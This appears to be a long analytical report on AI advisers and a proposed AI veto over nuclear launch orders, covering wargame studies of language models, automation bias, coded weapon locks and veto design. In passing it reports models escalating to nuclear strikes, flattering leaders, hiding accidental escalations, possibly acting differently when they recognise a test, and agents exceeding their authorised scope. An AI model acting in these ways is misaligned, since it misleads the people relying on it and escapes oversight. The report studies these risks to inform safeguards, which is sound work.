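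Even an accurate finding that the rival is afraid can be a reason to attack, because frightened states may strike first. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how. Let the damage from being struck first be 100, and the damage from striking first be 60, since some of the rival's weapons would survive and hit back. If neither side strikes, the damage is zero. If *p* is the chance that the rival will attack, then:

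expected damage from waiting = 100 × *p*

expected damage from striking first = 60

A leader who cares only about limiting the expected damage to his own country will strike first when *p* is above 60%. Suppose he puts *p* at 30%, but the AI then tells him that the rival is much more frightened than he thought and that *p* is really 70%. The expected damage from waiting rises from 30 to 70, so striking first looks better. But suppose the AI also finds that the rival is reacting to the leader's bombers, and that recalling them would cut *p* to 10%. Recalling them would reduce the expected damage to 10, much less than the expected damage from striking.

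The advice is peaceful because of the second finding, which corresponds to the part of Holmes and Wheeler's definition about recognising one's own role. An adviser that detected fear well but traced its causes poorly could persuade a leader to launch a first strike. The second finding must also come early enough for the leader to recall the bombers and for the rival to notice.

The calculation depends heavily on the forces each side has. If the rival can retaliate almost as hard after a first strike, for example because its missiles are on hidden submarines, the loss from striking first might be 95 instead of 60, and *p* would have to exceed 95% for a first strike to look worthwhile. Horowitz (2026) makes the related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are confident their own forces could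 retaliate after an attack.

*GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* focuses more on the risks posed by the form of the advice. Generative AI can produce detailed and emotionally compelling simulations of a rival's intentions and of how a crisis might escalate. The article argues that leaders who see many of these could come to regard nuclear war as a normal possibility. They could also become falsely certain that an ambiguous move is hostile. If both sides then react to AI-generated scenarios, they could cause a real crisis.

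The article also points out that language models tend to agree with their users, even at the expense of accuracy. This is a serious problem for Holmes and Wheeler's adviser, which is meant to correct a leader's view of the rival and so is useful only when it contradicts him. A president who is sure the other side is bluffing might get a well-written argument that he is right. The models may also have aggressive tendencies of their own. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports that models threatened nuclear strikes in nearly every simulated crisis. However, the article illustrates its own argument about leaders with fictional scenarios, so that argument is no better tested than the proposal it criticises.

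### An exercise in which players trusted people more

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the few exercises to give officials and experts machine advice in a simulated nuclear crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, ran the tabletop exercise with sponsorship from the US State Department. The players, who included policymakers and technical AI researchers, acted as national security advisers to a head of government during a crisis between four fictional countries.

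AI's role grew over the rounds. Players first decided whether to build AI into their nuclear command systems and how to respond when an adversary did so. They then dealt with software that combined several streams of data, an algorithm that used the combined data to support decisions, attacks on that algorithm, and finally AI help with targeting.

Players expressed more confidence in human sources of advice than in machines. The policymakers distrusted systems they found hard to understand, whether or not the systems were technically realistic. Some players said leaders have practice judging how much to trust human intelligence but no comparable sense of how much to trust an algorithm. Others replied that people may overestimate how accurate human intelligence is.

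The word "explainable" caused confusion because technical researchers used it for methods that reveal how a model reached an output, while policymakers often meant that an expert could explain the output to them. In a crisis, a president who had been promised an explainable system might expect one of these and get the other.

The players were also willing to leave AI systems running during the crisis to collect data on their accuracy, though some weren't comfortable using the results. If leaders ran a restraint adviser this way but didn't use its advice, it would leave a record to study later but have no effect on the crisis.

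These results are suggestive, but the exercise was designed to provoke discussion, and Wehsener and colleagues leave measuring the gap in trust to later research. They write that decision-makers with little technical background would probably have behaved very differently from this group, which included AI researchers who knew which questions to ask. Shanahan considers wargames and tabletop exercises crucial but insufficient, since no simulation can capture a whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

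The report came out in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few of the players can have had much experience with chatbots. The report suggests that distrust may fade as people become familiar with AI.

### When people trust the machine too much

Research on other kinds of work has found the opposite problem, that people rely too much on computers. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, define automation bias as people's tendency to trust, accept and follow what a computer produces. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* summarises studies in aviation, medicine and military operations in which people accepted false alarms, overlooked evidence that contradicted the machine and failed to check its advice against other sources.

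Erskine and Miller think that fluent language models will make this worse. A leader who reads a well-argued paragraph may assume that the model has weighed the evidence and thought about the ethics, when it has only produced likely text. The leader may also be tempted to treat the machine as responsible for the decision. A leader today could have an algorithm that seems easy to understand, which may be more dangerous than the opaque one used by the fictional country's leader in the 2023 exercise.

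Experience with AI may explain part of the contrast. The same 2026 article cites studies in which people with little exposure to AI tended to distrust it, while people with moderate familiarity often relied on it too much. Horowitz says trust can also be misplaced as a technology develops. During early hype, people overestimate a system and stop looking for errors. Later, the system improves faster than its reputation, and people ignore it when they should listen. He wants trust to match actual performance, which he calls calibration. He also says militaries have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems, so there is not yet enough evidence to measure its effect on the risk of war.

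Wehsener and colleagues found distrust at the beginning and expected it to fade, while Horowitz puts overconfidence first. They may be describing different people, since a military's enthusiasts can be overconfident about a system that its president has never used.

Leaders may also respond to AI advice by delaying. In a Taiwan crisis simulation that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, leaders put off decisions to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations instead of obeying or dismissing them, according to *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*. The article treats this delay as a danger because commanders need to decide quickly. But it is welcome to anyone who wants AI to restrain leaders, especially if the AI has recommended an attack. A president with less than ten minutes to respond to a missile warning, however, would not have time to examine the AI's reasoning.

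### Does advice to wait get a different hearing?

Writers who worry about automation bias usually have in mind a machine that recommends an attack. With a restraint adviser, the consequences are reversed.

| What leaders do | Advice to wait | Advice to act |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it when it is right | They escalate for no good reason | They fail to respond to a real threat |
| Follow it when it is wrong | They fail to respond to a real threat | They escalate for no good reason |

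If the main aim is to avoid an unnecessary nuclear war, trusting AI too much is worse than trusting it too little when it recommends acting, and the reverse is true when it recommends waiting. The distrust players showed in the 2023 exercise would protect a country from an aggressive AI adviser, but it would also make one that urges restraint useless.

Raising or lowering leaders' trust in AI doesn't solve this problem. If an adviser recommends waiting in 100 crises and is right in 90 of them, leaders who always follow it avoid 90 needless escalations and make 10 mistaken delays. Leaders who follow a random half of its advice avoid 45 needless escalations and make 5 mistaken delays on average, which halves both the benefit and the harm. To do better, they have to recognise which advice is wrong, and that requires reasons they can check against something other than the AI. A technical expert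 in the 2023 exercise distinguished between players treating an algorithm's output as a hypothesis, which somebody still had to verify, and using the algorithm to verify a hypothesis, in which case they took its output as confirmation.

In the 2023 exercise, players had few objections to "CasX", an algorithm for reducing casualties, but were much more divided over "DialY", which assessed the risk of escalation. Some thought DialY would be more useful if it also offered options for reducing that risk. Players seem to have been more comfortable with AI that helped them strike carefully than with AI that assessed whether the strike was wise. But casualties are also easier to estimate than escalation, so the reaction may have had nothing to do with restraint.

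Leaders could be either more or less willing to accept advice to wait than advice to launch. Waiting is easier to reverse than launching, which should make advice to wait easier to accept. But a leader who waits and loses his missiles has to explain why he listened to a computer. A commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that a person whose job is to launch a nuclear weapon will feel less pressure if AI has supported the decision, which probably makes a launch more likely. If that is right, advice against a launch should add to the pressure and make a launch less likely. The commentary relies on intuition rather than an experiment.

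A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give every participant the same crisis and ask for a decision, then show some of them advice to wait and others advice to act, attributing it to an AI in half the cases and to a human expert in the other half. Comparing how many people changed their minds in each group would show whether people discount a machine's advice to wait more than its advice to act. Some of the advice would also have to be wrong, so that researchers could measure how often people follow bad advice as well as how often they ignore good advice. Even then, the results would be weak evidence of how a president would respond, because the volunteers would have nothing at stake.

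### Banning AI advice on nuclear strategy

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), researchers at Harvard and the US Army War College, call for a binding ban on AI systems that make nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight. They also want governments either to ban AI advice on nuclear strategy or to limit it tightly with technically specific rules.

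The paper's case rests on how modern AI fails. It can perform badly in situations unlike its training data, and its performance can drift after deployment without operators noticing. Nobody can fully inspect the reasons for its outputs, and an adversary may manipulate those outputs. Human oversight is a poor remedy because people often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure. The paper also notes that the 2022 American promise to keep a human in the loop didn't mention AI advisers.

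This argument is strong against a crisis adviser, because testing is the usual way to address such failures and nobody can test advice on nuclear crises against a large number of real ones. In Erskine's report, the law professor Ashley Deeks recommends that states not replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate. But there is no agreed way to measure how accurately people or machines judge a rival's motives.

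Peters takes the opposite view of AI advice, though he isn't answering that paper directly. He agrees that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good, but he sees understanding escalation as a proper job for AI. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, recommended in 2021 restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that people misstate this as a broader ban. He wants AI throughout the rest of nuclear command. But the distinction does little to support the case for an AI crisis adviser, which would contribute to the decisions the commission wanted to protect.

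The ban that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose makes no exception for advice that favours restraint, and such an exception would be hard to write. A rule could let an AI suggest ways to calm a crisis and forbid it to recommend strikes. But if the AI could still warn that a particular strike would escalate the crisis, staff could ask it about every possible strike and choose one that drew no warning. Preventing this would require the AI to refuse to assess any strike, and then it couldn't object to one a president was about to order.

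A complete ban would also be hard to apply. Erskine and Miller note that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about war by collecting and analysing intelligence, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all agreed in late 2024 to supply models for American defence and security work. A president who allowed no AI advisers could still receive a model's assessment of the rival in a briefing signed by a human analyst.

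## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

A language model's assessment of a crisis may reach a president even if nobody has approved an AI adviser, so it matters what that assessment is likely to be. Researchers have had models play leaders or advisers in simulated crises and recorded their choices. Nobody has studied models in a real nuclear crisis.

The best-known study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states.

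### The King's College games

The two states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more than five times as many warheads as Beta, which has the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced its intended move and chose its actual one, which could be different.

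The models chose from a menu of 30 moves. Payne gave each move a number for scoring, but the models saw only the descriptions. Eight moves were concessions, from a symbolic gesture (−5) to complete surrender (−95). One move returned all forces to their positions before the crisis (0). Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests (3) to all-out conventional war (100). The nuclear moves started with an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration (125) and included a tactical strike on a military target (450), a threat to destroy major cities (850), and an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres (1,000).

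The side with the higher-numbered move gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game at once. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not include deaths. Payne also gave every nuclear move a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that made the move knew that the escalation was unintended.

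| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | Games in which either side reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Tactical use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Strategic threat (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% | At most 3 of 21 |

Gemini made the only deliberate move at 1,000. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and accidents raised both to 1,000.

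The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight concessions. Their mildest move was returning to the starting line, which accounted for 45 moves, or 6.9%. Payne calls the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming". The scoring offers a simpler explanation, since a player who conceded lost ground unless the opponent conceded more.

The accidents are more worrying for anyone who wants an AI crisis adviser to explain a rival's behaviour, because models mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts included an invitation to do so.

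### What the 95% counts

Most people who have heard of the study know it for the 95% figure. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) presented it as how often the models chose nuclear weapons. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one tactical detonation in 20 of the 21 matches.

The figure counts games in which either side made a move scored at 450 or above, even if it was the only such move in 40 turns. Twenty games qualified, and the only one that didn't was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

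Even "tactical use in 95% of games" may be slightly too strong. The range from 450 upwards includes two moves, at 850 and 950, that only threaten a strike. Payne mentions three strategic threats that apparently came before anyone had used a weapon, so fewer than 20 games may have included an actual strike. The count also seems to include accidents, because GPT-5.2's two accidental moves to 1,000 appear in the results.

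The share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals is also 95%, which may be why King's College London has described the result in two ways. Its *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* uses the figure for tactical nuclear use, while another of its announcements uses it for threats. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75% for tactical use. That figure may come from counting each player separately, which gives 32 out of 42, or 76%.

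The share of individual moves at 450 or above is far lower than the share of games that included one. Payne's appendix lists 28 such moves made before a game's last turn. Even if both players had also made one on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 moves, or about 11%. But an average game had about 31 moves, and if each had an independent 11% chance of reaching 450, about 97% of games would include at least one that did.

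### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by the deadline, the one holding more territory won. Half of these twelve games ended in an outright victory well before the deadline.

GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in one of six appearances and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 in all eight appearances and won three-quarters of its games. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. On the last turn of another, its stated reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude's and Gemini's average moves were about as aggressive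 with a deadline as without one.

Payne suspects that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint that gives way when defeat looks certain, but he can't test this from outside OpenAI. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's, because the games with and without deadlines used different scenarios. Two of the deadline scenarios threatened the player's country or government with destruction. But he mentions earlier rounds without an enforced deadline in which GPT-5.2 held back even when it was told that survival required striking first, which suggests that the deadline itself made some difference.

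GPT-5.2 was most aggressive in games with a deadline, which made losing final but did not give the model less time to think. A leader who is warned of an attack while missiles are still in their silos faces the same kind of deadline, and that is when an AI system meant to restrain a launch would matter most.

### Earlier and later simulations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues reported a similar result before Payne, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had five older models each play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

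Results from newer tests are more mixed. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI asked eight models to advise a named state in 76 escalation scenarios they had written. Each scenario had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear force. Less than 2% of each model's answers recommended using nuclear force, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

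In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country on the last move of a contest over a fictional resource. Only that country had nuclear weapons, retaliation was impossible, and a launch guaranteed victory. Several models recommended launching almost every time, even when the country was already certain to win.

Researchers used GPT-5.2 in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare its behaviour across them.

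| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, one multiple-choice question | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Reached 450 in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Reached 450 in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent, one move with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

The rows use different units, and a game gives a model many more chances to strike than a single question does, but the difference is too large for these two factors to explain fully. GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons depends on the situation it is given.

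Few studies compare models with people. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a 2024 wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the humans, but Touchent quotes a milder sentence from the study, which says that models' responses "can be more aggressive". None of the three 2026 studies gave its scenarios to human players. Payne calls his models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but he notes that the historical record covers only 80 years and includes no nuclear use in a crisis between great powers.

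### Prompts that reduce escalation

If a model's behaviour depends so much on its instructions, better instructions might restrain it. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using a simplified version of the 2024 game. Each country's moves earned a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

Asking the model to write down its thoughts on "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk" before it acted cut the average score by 57%, more than any other change. A more neutral request, to balance its objectives against the risk of an unwanted reaction, cut the score by 28%. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, cut it by 48%.

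Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from one small model, Mistral-7B, run ten times in each setting. They chose it because it had little safety training and should have been hard to restrain. Nuclear moves fell to zero with the de-escalation prompt, but the unmodified model had made only about six across its ten runs.

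The experiment shows that a few words in a prompt can make a model much less aggressive or much more so. In the version of Touchent's game where launching was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs. When Touchent added an instruction to do all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. With Japanese in place of English, the rate was 37%. Nobody would guess from reading these instructions that they affect nuclear restraint, so a government would have to test every change to a model's prompt.

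A lower escalation score is also poor evidence that a model would use a veto well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game can't measure whether countries achieved their aims. A prompt that makes a model object more often will reduce missed vetoes and increase wrongful refusals, but the score reflects only the first change.

A de-escalation prompt could make a model more cautious but worse at telling orders it should block from orders it should allow. In a hypothetical test with 100 orders of each kind, the model at first objects to 60 of the bad orders and 20 of the good ones. With the prompt, it objects to 90 of the bad orders and 70 of the good ones. It makes 30 fewer missed vetoes but 50 more wrongful refusals.

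### Role-play and the wording of the scenario

Sceptics can argue that these games measure how well a model follows a script. According to the briefing for Payne's first-strike scenario, whoever strikes first will probably survive, and success requires "decisive nuclear action". The alliance scenario includes a warning that backing down will make allies defect. Beta's leader is a dramatic gambler with a high tolerance for risk, and Gemini, playing this role, explained its threats in character. With these instructions, a model would escalate if it were playing its role well or trying to win, since the game awards territory to the more aggressive side.

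Payne anticipates part of this objection. Every model played both Alpha and Beta and kept its own style in each role. With identical briefings, GPT-5.2 was cautious in the open-ended games while Claude escalated steadily to strategic threats. In the first-strike scenario, Claude departed from the script by opening with a return to the starting line, because the briefing rated its intelligence about the enemy as only moderately reliable and acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent.

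This defence shows that the models differ from one another, but not that any of them would escalate as often under different rules. A version of the game in which neither player could win once either had used nuclear weapons would help to separate a willingness to use them from a desire to win.

The other studies have similar weaknesses. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. The launch rates therefore come from models that had been told they were playing a game. Jensen and colleagues avoided invented countries and victory points, but their list of options did not include private talks or a request for more information. When allowed to reject the list, models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

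Answers also vary when the crisis stays the same. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) found that rewording a prompt, or running it again, changed what models decided. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

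The critics are right that none of these percentages predicts what a model would do in a real crisis. But the sensitivity to wording still matters, because a model in a real command centre would also depend on a hurriedly written prompt that gave it a role and described what was at stake.

### From playing a leader to judging an order

A model that can only object could not have made any of the moves that drew press coverage to these studies. Its dangerous error would be failing to object to someone else's launch, and the simulations suggest several ways this could happen. A model that accepts nuclear use when defeat looks certain might be persuaded by a president who argues that it is. One that treats battlefield nuclear weapons as a normal tool, as Claude and Gemini did in Payne's games, might object only to attacks on cities. Because people tend to defer to machines, they could then take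 the model's silence as approval.

Inconsistency would be a problem even for a model that usually objected. If a model blocks a particular order in 80% of runs and staff may submit it five times, the chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Staff could also reword the order between attempts. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic strike raised one model's rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points. The rate varied more with the state being advised, averaging 31% across the models for North Korea and 10% for the United States, although some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

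A model might also be stricter as a judge than as a player. A judge has no territory to win, and several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about launching. But a refusal to answer isn't a reasoned objection. A model that refused to discuss any launch would block every order or none, depending on how engineers had programmed the system to treat a refusal.

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a model judges someone else's launch order. Jensen and colleagues cite only two other evaluations devoted to nuclear decisions, those by Payne and Touchent, and in both the model picks the move itself.

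An experiment to fill this gap would need right answers, which the existing studies lack. Researchers could supply them by giving the model a written mandate. For example, the mandate might require the model to object to any launch order based on a single unconfirmed sensor report, and to allow any order that follows a confirmed nuclear explosion on the country's territory. The researchers would then write a large set of case files, each containing the available evidence, the leader's order and the reasons for it. The mandate would require the model to object in about half the cases. Some files could use the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 with the details changed, since a model might recognise the originals.

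The same model would receive each file in three versions, casting it as the leader making the decision, an adviser to a leader who hadn't yet decided, or the reviewer of an order the leader had already given. If GPT-5.2 launched as the leader but objected to the same launch as the reviewer, Payne's results would be a poor guide to how it would behave with a veto. If it approved the launch in both roles, they would be a serious warning against giving it one.

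Researchers would also vary the deadline, the language and the persuasiveness of the leader's reasons, and submit each order several times. They would separately record missed vetoes, wrongful refusals and failures to answer. Military officers should judge the same files, because a model that misses one bad order in 20 might still do better than the people it is meant to check.

This experiment would measure how well a model applies a rule on paper. Real orders would include cases the mandate's drafters hadn't foreseen, and a model might behave differently if it recognised the files as a test. The experiment would also have to be large. A model that missed no vetoes in 300 independent cases could still have a true failure rate of nearly 1%, because a model with a 1% rate has about a 5% chance of missing none.

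## A lock that can refuse a launch order but cannot give one

A model that did well in such a test would still need some means of stopping an order. Since the early 1960s, engineers have fitted nuclear weapons with devices that can keep them from working, and Americans have argued for almost as long over whether another official should be able to block a president's launch order. An AI veto would combine a lock with a second opinion, and most of the evidence about it comes from experience with each.

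### Locks that already refuse

Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, began as a response to weak American control over its weapons abroad. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes on a Columbia University page about the locks that inspectors at allied airfields in Germany and Turkey found planes loaded with working nuclear weapons, ready to take off with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. One sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, who was with the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

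The earliest lock had a three-digit combination. Later versions had four digits, so that two people could each know half the code, and the most recent type on Bellovin's list takes twelve. On the advanced types, too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock will permanently disable the weapon, which has to go back to the factory.

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, describes devices that block a weapon for other reasons. A trajectory sensor keeps a warhead from arming until it detects the movements of a real flight. On some weapons, an active protection system destroys critical components when it senses tampering, without needing human approval. The United States therefore already has machines that can disable a nuclear weapon on their own. But these devices check for a code, a movement or a break-in, and engineers can specify the right response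 to each in advance.

The handbook also describes the two-person rule, which requires at least two vetted and trained people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. Launch crews also depend on codes that they don't have. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) explains that a launch order contains one code to unlock the weapons and another that must match a code in the crew's safe. Only the Pentagon war room and the alternate command centres hold the codes that go into the order. Blair adds that submarines would surface to confirm an order that arrived without any earlier increase in alert. The crew would then be checking whether a properly coded order made sense in the circumstances, which is a simple version of what an AI veto would do.

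None of these measures restrains the president. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) defines "use control" as measures that allow authorised use and prevent or delay unauthorised use, and makes the president the sole authority for using the weapons. A genuine order from the president therefore counts as authorised, even if it is unwise.

### Requiring a second official to agree

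Blair (2020) says in *Loose Cannons* that the defence secretary has no role in confirming a launch order, though many people believe he must confirm it. Strategic Command would normally receive the order at the same time as the launch crews. Its commander could try to cancel it, but up to 400 Minuteman missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision, so the cancellation would almost certainly come too late. Blair says the command system was designed to enable a quick launch, not to block one.

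Officials have tried to improvise a veto. During the Watergate scandal, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange orders from President Nixon. Blair thinks this may have been prudent but was legally dubious, unreliable and a bad precedent.

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, propose requiring two certifications before the United States could use nuclear weapons first. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy to do this.

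Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, both professors at Columbia, want to guard against two failures. The military might obey a president who orders a strike without good reason, or officers might refuse a president who has good reason. They argue that certification would help with both, since officers would have firm legal grounds to resist an uncertified order and much less reason to doubt a certified one. Certification would also make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to issue a false order.

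The political scientist Rachel Whitlark objects in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (2019) that even two extra officials would add delay and complexity, and that rivals might doubt American readiness. She would rather have these officials discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime. Blair considers the proposal one of the strongest of its kind, but warns that the attorney general's certificate will be a formality unless somebody first works out what would make a nuclear strike illegal.

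A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further and prohibit a first strike unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised the strike. Blair notes that a president who had this authorisation could still make a terrible decision later in the same crisis. By early 2022, Congress had not passed any law restructuring the launch decision, according to Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022).

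Betts and Waxman answer the worry about delay by exempting orders given while the country is under attack. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law-journal article, finds that proposals of this kind generally treat first use and retaliation differently. But any such exemption, including one for an AI veto, requires someone or something to establish that an attack is under way. If a warning from the sensors is enough, a false alarm like that of November 1979 would switch off the safeguard when the country needed it. If the exemption begins only after a nuclear explosion, the safeguard would still apply during false alarms but would also delay a launch on warning of a real attack.

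One clear advantage of a machine over a cabinet member is that it would always be available. Blair writes that in exercises and in real incidents involving foreign missile launches, key advisers often failed to join the emergency conference in time, and that sometimes the president would have been alone with the head of Strategic Command.

### What an AI veto would check

Detailed public proposals for an AI veto owned by a single state are hard to find. The suggestion that an AI agent might take over and prevent a launch, made at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, was a remark in a discussion. Lin comes closest in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, where he says AI could strengthen human control by helping to decide who gets near the weapons. It could continuously screen the records of people with access and flag worrying signs for human review, or recognise authorised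 people by the way they walk. A veto would instead have to assess a launch order. Lin calls the use of AI in the launch decision itself absurd.

A workable design would have to borrow from existing locks and from Betts and Waxman. It would most naturally go in the Pentagon war room, where staff check the president's identity, add the codes and send the order. Blair says preparing and sending the order takes a couple of minutes, so a fast machine could run its tests in that time without delaying an order that passed. Every alternate command centre with its own codes would need the same machine.

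| Test | What the machine would need | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the order authentic? | The president's codes, and perhaps his voice or face | Someone steals the codes or fakes the voice, or the machine fails to recognise the president |
| Is the warning sound? | Its own access to satellite and radar data | A fault affects the machine's data too, or an enemy blinds a sensor |
| Is the strike lawful? | The targets, the expected deaths and the reason for striking | The legal standard is so loose that it blocks nothing, or so strict that it blocks everything |

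The authenticity test is the smallest step beyond current practice. It would help against a forged order but would never stop an order that really came from the president. The warning test makes the same check as the false-alarm adviser, but with the power to block the launch if the warning appears false. It applies only when the president is responding to a reported attack.

The hardest test is whether a strike is lawful. In Whitlark's summary, the law of armed conflict requires force to be necessary and proportionate, and attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. Blair finds it hard to reconcile these principles with a target plan of more than 1,500 aim points, hundreds of them inside cities. Military lawyers have nonetheless certified the plans as legal in certain circumstances. An AI that followed the lawyers' reading would probably approve any strike already in the plans,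 while one that followed Blair's might refuse most of them, including retaliation. People would have to settle this dispute before they could build the test.

The designers must also decide who, if anyone, can override a refusal. Nobody can override a hard veto. A soft veto might hold the order for twelve hours, or until the defence secretary and attorney general both agreed to release it, in which case the AI would trigger Betts and Waxman's procedure.

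The design is fail-closed if a launch order can go out only after the machine sends a "release" signal, because a broken machine then blocks every order. It is fail-open if the order goes out unless the machine sends a "hold" signal, because a broken machine then blocks nothing. An enemy could destroy a fail-closed machine to prevent retaliation, while someone determined to launch could cut the power to a fail-open one.

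Nuclear warheads contain parts called weaklinks, which stop working in a fire or crash before other safety barriers fail, so a badly damaged warhead can't explode. Planners built the command system with the opposite aim, adding spare centres and routes so that damage would not stop an order. An AI veto would add a safeguard like the weaklink to a system designed to get orders through.

In an invented example of a soft veto, a president orders a strike on a rival's missile base during a tense week, although no sensor has reported a launch. The codes are correct, so the order passes the authenticity test. The machine finds no warning of an attack and no legal certificate, so it holds the order and alerts the two officials, who can release it. If satellites and radars had both reported incoming missiles, the machine would have let the order through at once. If only the satellites had reported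 them, it would have held the order until the radars could confirm the attack, and the wait would have used up several of the president's few remaining minutes.

### An error that does not start a war

The main argument for letting an AI refuse a launch order but not give one is that an AI that can launch may start a nuclear war by mistake. If an AI that can only refuse makes a mistake, either the weapons stay where they are or an order goes ahead as it would have without the AI.

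A launch today needs a human order and a crew that carries it out. If an AI system has a veto, a launch also needs the system not to block it. This added condition can stop some launches, but it can't produce one that the existing conditions would have prevented.

This holds only if the existing conditions for a launch remain as strong as before. Officers who expect the machine to catch bad orders may examine them less carefully, and a president may take the lack of a veto as approval. The machine could then fail to veto a mistaken launch that people would have prevented without it. A wrongful refusal can also do terrible harm without starting a war, for example by leaving a country unable to respond to an attack.

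The argument also requires that the machine be unable to launch, and its good behaviour is weak evidence of that. A language model trained never to order a strike may still be able to order one if it has access to the communications system. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that safety reviews may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended.

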